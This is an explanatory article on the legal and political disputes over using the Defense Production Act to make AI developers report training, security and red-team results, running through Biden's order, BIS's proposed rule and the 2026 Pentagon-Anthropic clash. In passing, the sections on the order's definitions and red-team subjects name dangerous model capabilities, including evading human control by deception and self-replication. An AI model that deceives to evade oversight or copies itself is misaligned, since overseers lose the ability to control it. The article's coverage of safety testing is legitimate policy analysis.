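# Legal and political disputes over using the Defense Production Act to regulate AI developers

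## What did the government require AI developers to report, and under what law?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that lets the president direct, fund and question private industry for the national defense. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to require developers of the largest AI models to tell the government how they trained and protected those models and what their safety tests had found. Critics said that a power to survey defense industries cannot support ongoing safety regulation, while defenders said that the DPA's text is broad enough. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the dispute continued in his administration's dealings with AI developers in 2026.

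### The Act

The U.S. Congress passed the Defense Production Act on September 8, 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. Its seven titles included drastic powers for the government to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer credit. Those powers had all lapsed by mid-1953, and Congress later repealed the four titles that contained them.

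Three titles of the Act remain in force. Title I lets the government require companies to accept its orders and fill them before those of other customers, and lets it allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III mainly provides loan guarantees and other financial support for production that the national defense needs. Title VII contains the Act's definitions and general provisions, including Section 705, which lets the government demand information.

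The whole Act depends on the term "national defense", which Congress defined much more broadly than the phrase suggests. It covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, and "any directly related activity", as well as emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that their loss would severely weaken national security, which Congress defined to include economic security and public health or safety. Biden's order defined the AI models it covered in nearly the same words, probably deliberately.

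### Section 705

Section 705 allows the president to question "any person". The Act defines a person as an individual, a corporation, a partnership, any other organized group, or a state or local government. It defines "defense contractor" separately, and Section 705 does not use that term. The president can therefore question a company that has never sold anything to the military.

The means the president may use are just as broad. He may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to obtain information, require reports, make people keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony.

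The Act lets the president request whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act and the rules and orders under it. This authority "includes" gathering information for industry studies, which assess whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense. Much of the legal argument over AI reporting is about how broadly to interpret these two purposes.

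Before the government uses its Section 705 power, a competent authority must define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and officials must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A company may supply certified copies of its records instead of producing the originals elsewhere, and a subpoenaed witness may bring a lawyer. Section 705 also restricts what officials may disclose.

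Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If someone defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Prison and contempt of court are more serious than the fine, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train one of the largest models.

A 2012 executive order delegated the president's survey power to the Commerce Department. The department passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls.

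### An ordinary industrial base survey

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses Section 705 mainly to send mandatory questionnaires, usually because the Defense Department, NASA or another agency has requested a study of an industry. In a filing for its survey of microelectronics makers, BIS counted nearly 100 such surveys and assessments over 30 years.

A recent survey covers additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. BIS and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) are sending it to about 500 manufacturers, material producers and service providers, as Newsroom America reported in *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). Notices began going out on November 16, 2026. The questions cover capital spending, how heavily firms use their machines, where they get metal powder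 and other feedstock, and how they integrate software. The two departments want to know why qualifying a printed part for military use costs so much and takes so long, and they plan to use the combined answers to develop a joint strategy.

The burden on each company is small. In *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* (2025), a notice about its whole survey program, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected 28,000 respondents a year at an average of 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours in all, and listed the frequency of the surveys as "On Occasion". In the program's supporting statement, BIS put the range at 8 to 14 hours and explained that a survey usually asks for three years of past data and one year of estimates. BIS typically delivers a report within 12 to 18 months of the request for a study. At the federal salary rate BIS uses in its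 cost estimate, a response costs about $636 in staff time. The estimate also assumes that a quarter of the companies will not answer, although answering is compulsory.

Under the survey regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company must give a complete answer by the date in the cover letter, and extensions generally last no more than two weeks. A company cannot refuse to answer because of a private non-disclosure agreement. BIS may exempt a firm that has been in business for less than a year, has no physical presence in the United States or has nothing to do with the subject of the survey.

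### Section 4.2 of the order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automatically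 finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

Nobody can measure that kind of risk before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The threshold for a model was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running constantly at its peak would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations, and real training runs on it would take longer.

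Model developers had to report three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights (its trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy of it), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously in order to find its flaws, together with whatever the company had done in response.

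Owners of clusters had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

Biden's order required developers to supply their information "on an ongoing basis". The law-firm summary on JD Supra repeats that phrase and describes these duties as among the order's most notable and binding parts. The duty had no end point, whereas a company is finished with an ordinary survey once it returns it, and that difference matters a good deal to the legal case against the order.

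### From the first survey to the rescission

The Commerce Department had until January 29, 2024 to impose the reporting requirement. On January 26, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. BIS called this a "pilot survey" in a press release that September. It is presumably the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" that BIS later listed among its completed surveys, alongside studies of influenza vaccines and older types of computer chip. If so, BIS made its first demand through its ordinary survey program.

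BIS then tried to make the duty permanent. On September 11, 2024, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, with comments due by October 11. The rule would have added a section on "on-going reporting," Section 702.7, to the survey regulations. Each quarter, any American company or person above the thresholds would have had to email BIS about covered activities, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would have replied with questions, and the respondent would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered the order's three subjects and any other information about the models' safety and reliability or about risks to national security. For clusters, BIS proposed to count only machines linked by networks faster than 300 gigabits per second. A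 separate survey would have covered models trained on biological data.

BIS tied each question to defense. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether the defense industry could get them. It asked about safety tests because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment, and about cybersecurity because a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate would be useless to the armed forces. It also asked what dangerous abilities the developers had found, because adversaries might use capable models to develop weapons.

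BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced, because the order's threshold at the time exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It planned to collect the reports under the same paperwork clearance as its ordinary surveys, and judged that the extra hours were too few to change the estimate for the whole program.

The rule never became final. On July 20, 2026, the survey rules still ended at Section 702.6 in the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online edition of the commerce regulations. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction to question AI developers continuously but did not change the survey power. BIS's 2025 notice about its surveys cites Section 705 and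 two older executive orders, but not Biden's, as its authority.

### One training run under the proposed rule

Suppose that BIS had made the rule final before 2025 began. A developer plans a single training run above 10^26 operations, from August to November 2025, and nothing on that scale afterwards. Its filings would have looked like this:

| Due date | What the developer sends to BIS |
|---|---|
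| April 15, 2025 | Notice of the August run, which falls within the next six months. Then, within 30 days of receiving BIS's questions, answers on training plans, security, weights and any red-team results for earlier covered models |
| July 15, 2025 | A second notice of the planned run, and answers to BIS's questions, with any changes |
| October 15, 2025 | Notice that the run is under way, and answers |
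| January 15, 2026 | Notice for the quarter in which the run ended, and answers that now include any red-team results for the new model |
| April 15, 2026 to October 15, 2027 | Seven quarterly emails affirming that there is nothing to report |

If BIS found a filing incomplete, the developer would have had 14 days to correct it, and seven days to answer any follow-up question. A single four-month training run would have kept the company in correspondence with BIS for two and a half years. A developer that trained a new large model every year would have had to keep reporting indefinitely.

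A 3D-printing firm in the 2026 survey fills in one questionnaire, which takes a day and a half by BIS's average. The firm then has nothing more to do unless BIS returns the form as incomplete. The announced topics are costs, machines, supplies and software, and do not include whether the firm's products could be dangerous.

BIS estimated that reporting would take all the AI companies together 5,000 hours a year, about the same as an ordinary survey of 500 manufacturers, which takes 5,500 hours at 11 hours each. But if 15 AI companies had split those 5,000 hours, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, roughly thirty times what an ordinary survey takes. A company would have had to spend that time again the next year if it was still training models above the threshold.

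## Does Section 705 authorize continuing safety reports?

No court ever ruled on the reporting duty. Nobody had sued over it by July 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* by Charlie Bullock and colleagues. The order was still unchallenged when Trump rescinded it, as Mark and Scher noted in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). Judges have said little about the rest of the Act either. Outside foreign investment, most of the leading cases date from the 1950s, according to Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021). Lawyers therefore have to argue from the Act's text, how presidents have used it, and general rules about presidential power.

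The case for the duty needs four claims to hold:

1. AI developers belong to the industrial base that supports the national defense.
2. The results of their safety tests bear on what that industrial base can do.
3. A power to obtain information for industry studies covers reports that repeat indefinitely.
4. No wider legal doctrine forbids the government to use the power in this way.

*Executive Orders on AI* (2025) disputes every claim except the third. Ashley Mehra wrote the brief as a Yale law student for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University.

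### AI developers and the industrial base

The Act links the international competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support the national defense. BIS pointed out that makers of military equipment were already using AI. It also argued in the Federal Register that other countries are building the most capable models into their defenses, so American defense companies will have to do the same to keep up. On that view, a developer with no military customers still matters as a possible supplier.

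Mehra's main objection is that presidents have historically used the Act to deal with shortages of tangible things. Truman and Eisenhower gave priority to defense contracts during the Korean War, and Eisenhower also stockpiled minerals. Carter funded research into synthetic fuels during the energy crisis of the 1970s. Trump and Biden used the Act to get ventilators and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI, by contrast, is not scarce. Mehra puts the market's revenue at more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order. By the same standard, she thinks Trump exceeded the Act when he ordered meat-processing plants to stay open, and Biden did when he used it to speed up the production of baby formula.

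This history is less damaging than it looks, because most of it concerns Titles I and III, which exist to get goods made and delivered. The government surveys an industry to find out whether it has a shortage or some other weakness, so it can hardly need to prove a shortage first. BIS also set a direct precedent in 1994 when it carried out a "critical technology assessment" of American artificial intelligence, which was no more tangible then than it is now. Writing for a Georgetown University research center two and a half years before Biden's order, Baker concluded that the Act applies to AI. Baker also warned that many AI companies had never belonged to the Cold War defense establishment and that questioning them would bring "challenge and controversy".

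Bullock and colleagues called two other public objections "legally dubious". One is that the Act is about production, not restriction, but a company that has to report on a model can still build and sell it. The other is that AI is not a national emergency, but Section 705 does not require one, and a passage of the Act that Mehra quotes expressly covers defense requirements in "peacetime". The government's first claim is probably its safest.

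### Safety tests and the industry's capabilities

Mehra accepts that Section 705 is broadly worded and would give the president "significant discretion" to require reports from AI developers. But she argues that Congress tied this discretion to "the enforcement or administration" of the Act, so the information must serve the Act's purpose. In her view, that purpose is to make sure that goods and services critical to the national defense are available. She finds no such link in Biden's order. The aims she lists include ethical development, the labeling of AI-generated content, and protection against fraud, bias and job losses. She suspects that the reports were really meant to inform future regulation.

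Mark and Scher agree with her about the Act's purpose, describing it as a tool for increasing supply, "not instituting safety regulations". Their doubts carry some weight because they want the government to restrict dangerous AI and would presumably welcome a law that already allowed it.

But the aims Mehra lists come from the opening statements of purpose and principle in a very long order, most of which had nothing to do with the DPA. Section 4.2 was much narrower, and BIS gave a defense reason for each kind of information it wanted.

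Some of those reasons are better than others. A military buyer obviously needs to know whether a model is reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with it. The link is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities. BIS wanted red-team results on four subjects:

- whether a model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons;
- whether it can discover and exploit software flaws;
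- whether it can use tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it can replicate itself.

Knowing that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen gives BIS very little information about whether missile manufacturers can get good software. BIS replied that the government might have to invest in the defense industry to counteract such abilities, or to ensure that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. Investing in industry is a classic use of the Act, but checking whether a private company's safeguards are adequate looks much more like safety regulation, so Mehra has a point there.

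The government could instead rely on the Act's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that can break into a power company's network is clearly relevant to both. A court would then have to decide whether the information must help the government take an action the Act authorizes or need only concern a subject the Act covers. Red-team results on biological weapons would easily meet the second standard but might well fail the first.

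### Reports that never end

Bullock and colleagues are generally sympathetic to the government's position, but the duty's duration troubled them. They point out that past surveys examined an industry at a particular time. BIS openly said in the Federal Register that advances in AI required it to conduct an "ongoing assessment" of the industry.

When President George H. W. Bush signed the Act's renewal in 1992, he objected even to ordinary surveys under Section 705, saying that using it to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the remark is not binding, but they take it as a sign that Biden's use of the power was unusually aggressive.

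Bush's objection is much weaker now. Congress added the sentence about industry studies in 2003, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code (2017), and so approved the kind of peacetime study that had bothered him. It is doubtful that Congress approved anything more, since the studies BIS was known for each came to an end.

The text of Section 705 supports the government's position more than the history does. It lets the president act "by regulation", and a regulation normally applies until someone repeals it. He may also require "reports" and the keeping of records, which suggests he is not limited to one questionnaire per company. The power "includes" industry studies, so Congress apparently meant them as only one use of it. The duty also would not have been permanent, because Section 705 is subject to the Act's termination clause and Congress has to keep renewing the Act.

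A more practical problem is that officials must define an inquiry's scope in advance and check that no agency already has adequate data. BIS handled the data condition sensibly by proposing that companies that had fully answered its January 2024 survey would have to report only additions, updates and changes. The scope condition is harder to meet because BIS also wanted "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security, which seems hard to define in advance. A company challenging the rule would probably have started with that request, although BIS could have deleted it and kept the rest.

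### Limits from outside the Act

Even if the words of Section 705 cover the duty, a court might read them more narrowly because of general principles about presidential power. Mehra relies first on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision about an order that President Bill Clinton issued under the Procurement Act. That law also has broad wording, letting the president act as he "shall deem necessary" to carry it out. By Mehra's account, the court still required a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes, and a general benefit to the government was not enough. An AI order would likewise have to explain how its reports help secure goods and services for the national defense. Biden's order did little to explain this. BIS's proposed rule did much more, so a lawsuit against the rule would have been harder to win on this ground than one against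 the order alone.

She also cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court blocked Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, but only to show that courts will not blindly accept a president's view of his own authority. The case supports that point, but it does not settle the dispute over Section 705, because Truman had no statute that let him take the mills, whereas Section 705 expressly lets the president question companies.

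Courts have also become less deferential to agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Mark and Scher explain that judges may still consider how carefully an agency reasoned and whether it has been consistent over time. BIS could point to several pages of reasoning, but it would have more trouble showing consistency, given how it had used the power before.

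Mehra's last argument relies on the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Mehra expects AI companies to spend heavily on disclosures and to lose business if reporting delays their products. As evidence of political significance, she notes that legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. She admits that she has no dollar figures for the costs and that courts have mostly applied the doctrine to agency regulations rather than presidential orders.

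The argument is weak without those figures. BIS expected all the companies together to spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. The Supreme Court's major questions cases have involved $430 billion of student debt and an eviction ban worth nearly $50 billion. Mark and Scher say there is "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a system requiring government approval before AI models are released, and cite more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. But that figure measures investment in the industry, not the burden of reporting, and a company that has filed its report does not need permission to release a model. Mark and Scher also acknowledge that Section 705 might let the government require computing providers to report large training runs.

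The doctrine may be a bigger problem for other parts of the DPA. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, argues that the Act contains the kind of broad language that the Court has recently found unclear. Ward, who runs the Pentagon's industrial base division, worries mainly that defense companies might sue to resist large compulsory orders in a crisis. A company has much less reason to sue over a questionnaire than over an order of that kind.

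Mark and Scher also expect AI regulation to face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. But their analysis concerns rules that would stop people from releasing models or publishing research, which the reporting duty did not do.

### What the 2026 tariff ruling changed

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. Trump had used the 1977 law, which lets the president "regulate" importation in an emergency, to impose tariffs on imports from almost every trading partner. The case is the Court's most important recent decision on how broadly a president can read an old statute.

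The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts applied it, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Kagan and two colleagues thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, and the three dissenters thought the law did authorize tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only the parts of Roberts's opinion about the statute's words and context therefore bind lower courts.

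Commentators disagree about where this leaves the doctrine. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, calls it "more tenuous", while Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers its future far from settled. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky counted at least five justices, and probably six, who would apply the doctrine only if the power is unheralded, transforms the official's role and has great economic and political significance. Continuing safety reports were certainly new, and it is debatable whether they would have transformed BIS from a surveyor of industry into a safety monitor. But their economic significance was small, and on Sarinsky's count a challenger has to prove all three conditions.

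The binding part of the ruling matters more for Section 705, and each side can draw support from it. The justices interpreted "regulate" in light of the verbs around it, none of which covered raising revenue, and refused to read a power to tax into a more general word. The government does not have this problem with Section 705, which names reports, records and inspections. The Court also contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, under which it had once upheld import fees. Section 705's wording, "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", is very similar.

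The majority's discussion of history helps the critics. No president had ever found a tariff power in IEEPA, and six justices called this "strong evidence that it does not exist." The DPA is 27 years older than IEEPA, and none of the commentators on Section 705 identifies an earlier president who used it to demand continuing safety reports. In 2024, Bullock and colleagues called the duty unusual, mostly as a political and historical observation. After the tariff ruling, a challenger could present the same fact as evidence of what the statute means.

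Mehra's largest concession is that courts would probably uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Judges tend to defer to presidents on foreign affairs, as they did in 2018 when the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries. She would still require a concrete connection to defense capabilities, a specific, identifiable threat, and measures that meet a tangible defense need. In the ruling, Roberts refused to exempt tariffs from the major questions doctrine on foreign-affairs grounds because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. He left open whether other powers might be exempt, and the three dissenters wanted a foreign-affairs exception. The ruling therefore leaves her concession intact. That concession considerably narrows her disagreement with the government, because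 she accepts that a president may sometimes compel AI developers to reveal their models' weaknesses.

### Four demands under two readings

How much the two sides differ in practice depends on what the government asks for. On a narrow reading, close to Mehra's, the information must serve a tangible defense need or address a specific foreign threat. On a broad reading, the president may ask about anything that reasonably concerns the national defense as Congress defined it. Baker comes close to the broad reading, calling Section 705 "clearly written" and its authority "strong", and suggesting that the government could use it to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs.

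| Demand | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| One-time survey of computing capacity | Lawful, since defense work needs this physical resource | Lawful |
| Quarterly notice of large training runs | Lawful if it serves a defined study or addresses a specific foreign threat; otherwise doubtful | Lawful for as long as the power remains in force |
| Red-team results | Lawful for the reliability and security of models that defense companies might use; doubtful for misuse in general | Lawful, since national defense includes homeland security and infrastructure protection |
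| Handing over a model for testing | Unlawful | Uncertain |

BIS could make the quarterly notices much safer from legal challenge by giving them an end date and a stated question, such as whether American companies will have enough computing power for defense work over the next three years. It would lose little, because it could start a new study when the old one finished. Careful drafting would do less to protect the requirement to report red-team results, since the tests that matter most for public safety often have the weakest connection to defense supply.

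Compelled testing would be the hardest requirement to justify under the statute. Ball and Frazier (2026) considered it in *Kicking the Tires* after reports that the Trump administration might seek "first access" to powerful new models. They see the information power as a modest tool for finding weak points in supply chains, within a title that Congress wrote mainly to help administer the rest of the Act. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities."

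The government's best answer would be that Section 705 also lets officials inspect a company's "property". A model is arguably property, and testing it arguably counts as inspection. But that argument would support a visit to the developer's premises more easily than a demand for a copy of the model. It would not let the government delay a release until its testers had finished, because Section 705 contains no power to hold a product back. Ball and Frazier instead recommend that developers voluntarily give new models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation two or three weeks before general release. The leading developers were already letting the center test their models without a legal order.

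## Who called this executive overreach, who defended it, and how did positions change?

Republican objections to the reporting duty began about six weeks after Biden signed his order. In December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called his use of the DPA inconsistent and concerning. Axios (2023) reported that she faulted Biden for using the DPA's emergency powers on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Her complaint was mostly about Biden's priorities, but other critics soon disputed his authority to use the DPA this way.

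### The case against Biden's order

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in January 2024 that "there's not a national emergency" on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*. He added that regulating AI was "not necessarily what the Defense Production Act was made for". The emergency argument is legally weak because Section 705 does not require an emergency, but other critics kept making it.

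The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, said Biden's order violated AI developers' privacy and property rights. The same objection would apply to every industrial base survey, since they all require companies to hand over private business information. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the group also warned of a "backdoor licensing regime", although Section 4.2 did not let officials refuse permission for anything. It also doubted that even the most advanced models could help with hacking or biological weapons, but the events of June 2026 undermined its doubt about hacking.

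Twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Department in February 2024 that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Their letter came up repeatedly at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on March 21, recorded in *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024). Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, called Biden's use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal". She said the country was not at war and AI was not going away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset".

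Three of the four witnesses agreed with her. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, said that Section 4.2 put "an entire industry segment" under surveillance for risks that had nothing to do with production. He argued that the United States had no shortage of AI and that the duty would produce only sensitive paperwork. He also said that the order contained no limiting principle, so a later president could demand the same information from any new industry.

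The critics were less careful about the Act's history. Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said they knew of no earlier case. But BIS had run dozens of mandatory surveys, and Chilson's written testimony mentioned such assessments. Later in the hearing, he made the more defensible claim that nobody had used the Act for a regulatory purpose before.

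### Objections to the law and objections to regulation

Many critics argued both that Biden lacked the authority to impose the requirement and that the requirement was a bad idea. Only the first objection would disappear if Congress passed the same requirement.

| Objection | Who made it | Would an act of Congress answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no emergency | Rounds, Mace, Chilson | Yes |
| The DPA is for increasing production | The attorneys general, Chilson, Thierer | Yes |
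| The president is doing Congress's job | Chilson, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute | Yes |
| Reporting violates privacy and property rights | National Taxpayers Union | No |
| The government cannot keep the data safe | Mace, Chilson, Thierer | No |
| Reporting will slow American AI and help China | Mace, Thierer | No |

Mace had reason to worry about security because hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account the year before. Chilson predicted that some companies would keep their models just below the reporting threshold or move abroad.

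In his written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) separated the legal argument from the policy argument. He accepted that Biden could tell agencies to gather information and apply their existing powers to AI, even where he doubted that the results would justify the cost. But he also opposed the policy, telling the subcommittee that there was no reason to single out AI for special rules. Thierer wanted Congress to give AI developers "a green light". Rounds, by contrast, had worked with the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation, so his objection seems to have been mainly to the legal tool.

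### How officials and Democrats defended the duty

Raimondo announced the first survey in January 2024 at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The administration's basic justification was that AI threatened national security.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, gave a broader reason a few days later. In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), he said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies "need to meet that bar". This argument was popular but legally unhelpful, because Section 4.2 set no safety bar for release, and mentioning one made the reporting duty sound like the consumer regulation its critics said it was. Buchanan also said the administration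 wanted regulators to be "prepared to manage this technology", which fits Mehra's suspicion that the reports were meant to inform future rules.

Raimondo came closer to the legal question that June, when Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told her that the companies had "nothing to do with our defense supply chain". She replied that "it's not tanks and missiles", but that modern defense depends on AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which published the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), complained that she had not identified any shortage. Her answer was a reasonable case for treating AI as part of the defense industry, but it did not explain why the government needed to see safety tests.

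At the March hearing, Democrats mostly argued that somebody had to act. Gerry Connolly of Virginia said that this was "not a serious Congress" because it had passed 31 laws, about half of them naming post offices, and none of its AI bills had become law. He said the president therefore had an obligation to step in. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, agreed that Biden had turned to the DPA because Congress had not legislated. She added that the Act supported only a few parts of the order, that its critics were confusing accountability with surveillance, and that clear expectations would help companies innovate.

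William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, replied that Congress's slowness "does not give the President the right to legislate for us". He was right that the president gains no power when Congress fails to act, but his point assumes that Biden had no statute to rely on. If Section 705 covers the reports, Congress had already given the president the power to require them, and its recent inaction is irrelevant. The defenders at the hearing would have done better to argue from the Act's text, as BIS did six months later in its proposed rule.

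### Hegseth's threat to use Title I

The next major dispute over the DPA and AI involved a much more coercive part of the Act. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the DPA to make it tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). KRPS (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official said the military would use Anthropic's tools whether or not the company wanted it to.

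Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called that "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting requirement. A company that files a report still decides what to make, whom to sell it to and on what terms, but under Title I the government can take those decisions away. Its mildest power is to make a company fill the government's orders first. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate its services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for the national defense. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far it reaches.

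Rozenshtein thought the legality of an order would depend on what Hegseth demanded. One possible demand was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same model on different terms, which the allocation power seems to allow. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of its product, that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that the Act does not clearly require a company to supply something it does not make. Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, but the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein considered the question open, though the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

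The other possibility was an order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards. This would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compared it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge rejected one of those attempts. The government would have had a stronger position against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple, because the DPA expressly lets it compel companies and the law the FBI relied on did not. But forced retraining might have violated the First Amendment, if courts treat a developer's training choices as expression.

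Under Biden's order, the government had already used the DPA to question AI developers. That would have helped Hegseth in one respect, by making it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not apply to AI at all.

Hegseth apparently never issued a DPA order. On February 27, according to Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on March 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written after early August, recounts the administration's fight with the company and mentions the designation and the export controls that followed in June, but no DPA order.

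The two threats were hard to reconcile. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* points out that a DPA order would have treated Anthropic's technology as indispensable to national defense, while the designation treated it as a danger. That same Friday, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal with prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two limits Anthropic had wanted.

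Democratic senators now argued that this was overreach. Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said the DPA was for emergencies and national security, not for helping Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies". In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, they warned that Hegseth would destroy bipartisan support for a strong Act. Senator Elissa Slotkin blamed Congress for failing to set limits on military AI and wanted Hegseth to allow more time. Connolly had made a similar complaint about Congress in 2024, but used it to justify presidential action.

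Republicans were divided, but few criticized Hegseth directly. Thom Tillis of North Carolina called the public ultimatum "sophomoric" and said Congress should weigh in on any tool capable of mass surveillance. Roger Wicker, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was more relaxed. He told Axios that the military had "other sources" if Anthropic refused (*Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*, 2026).

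### Voluntary review and the export-control letter

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders objected, and the final order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

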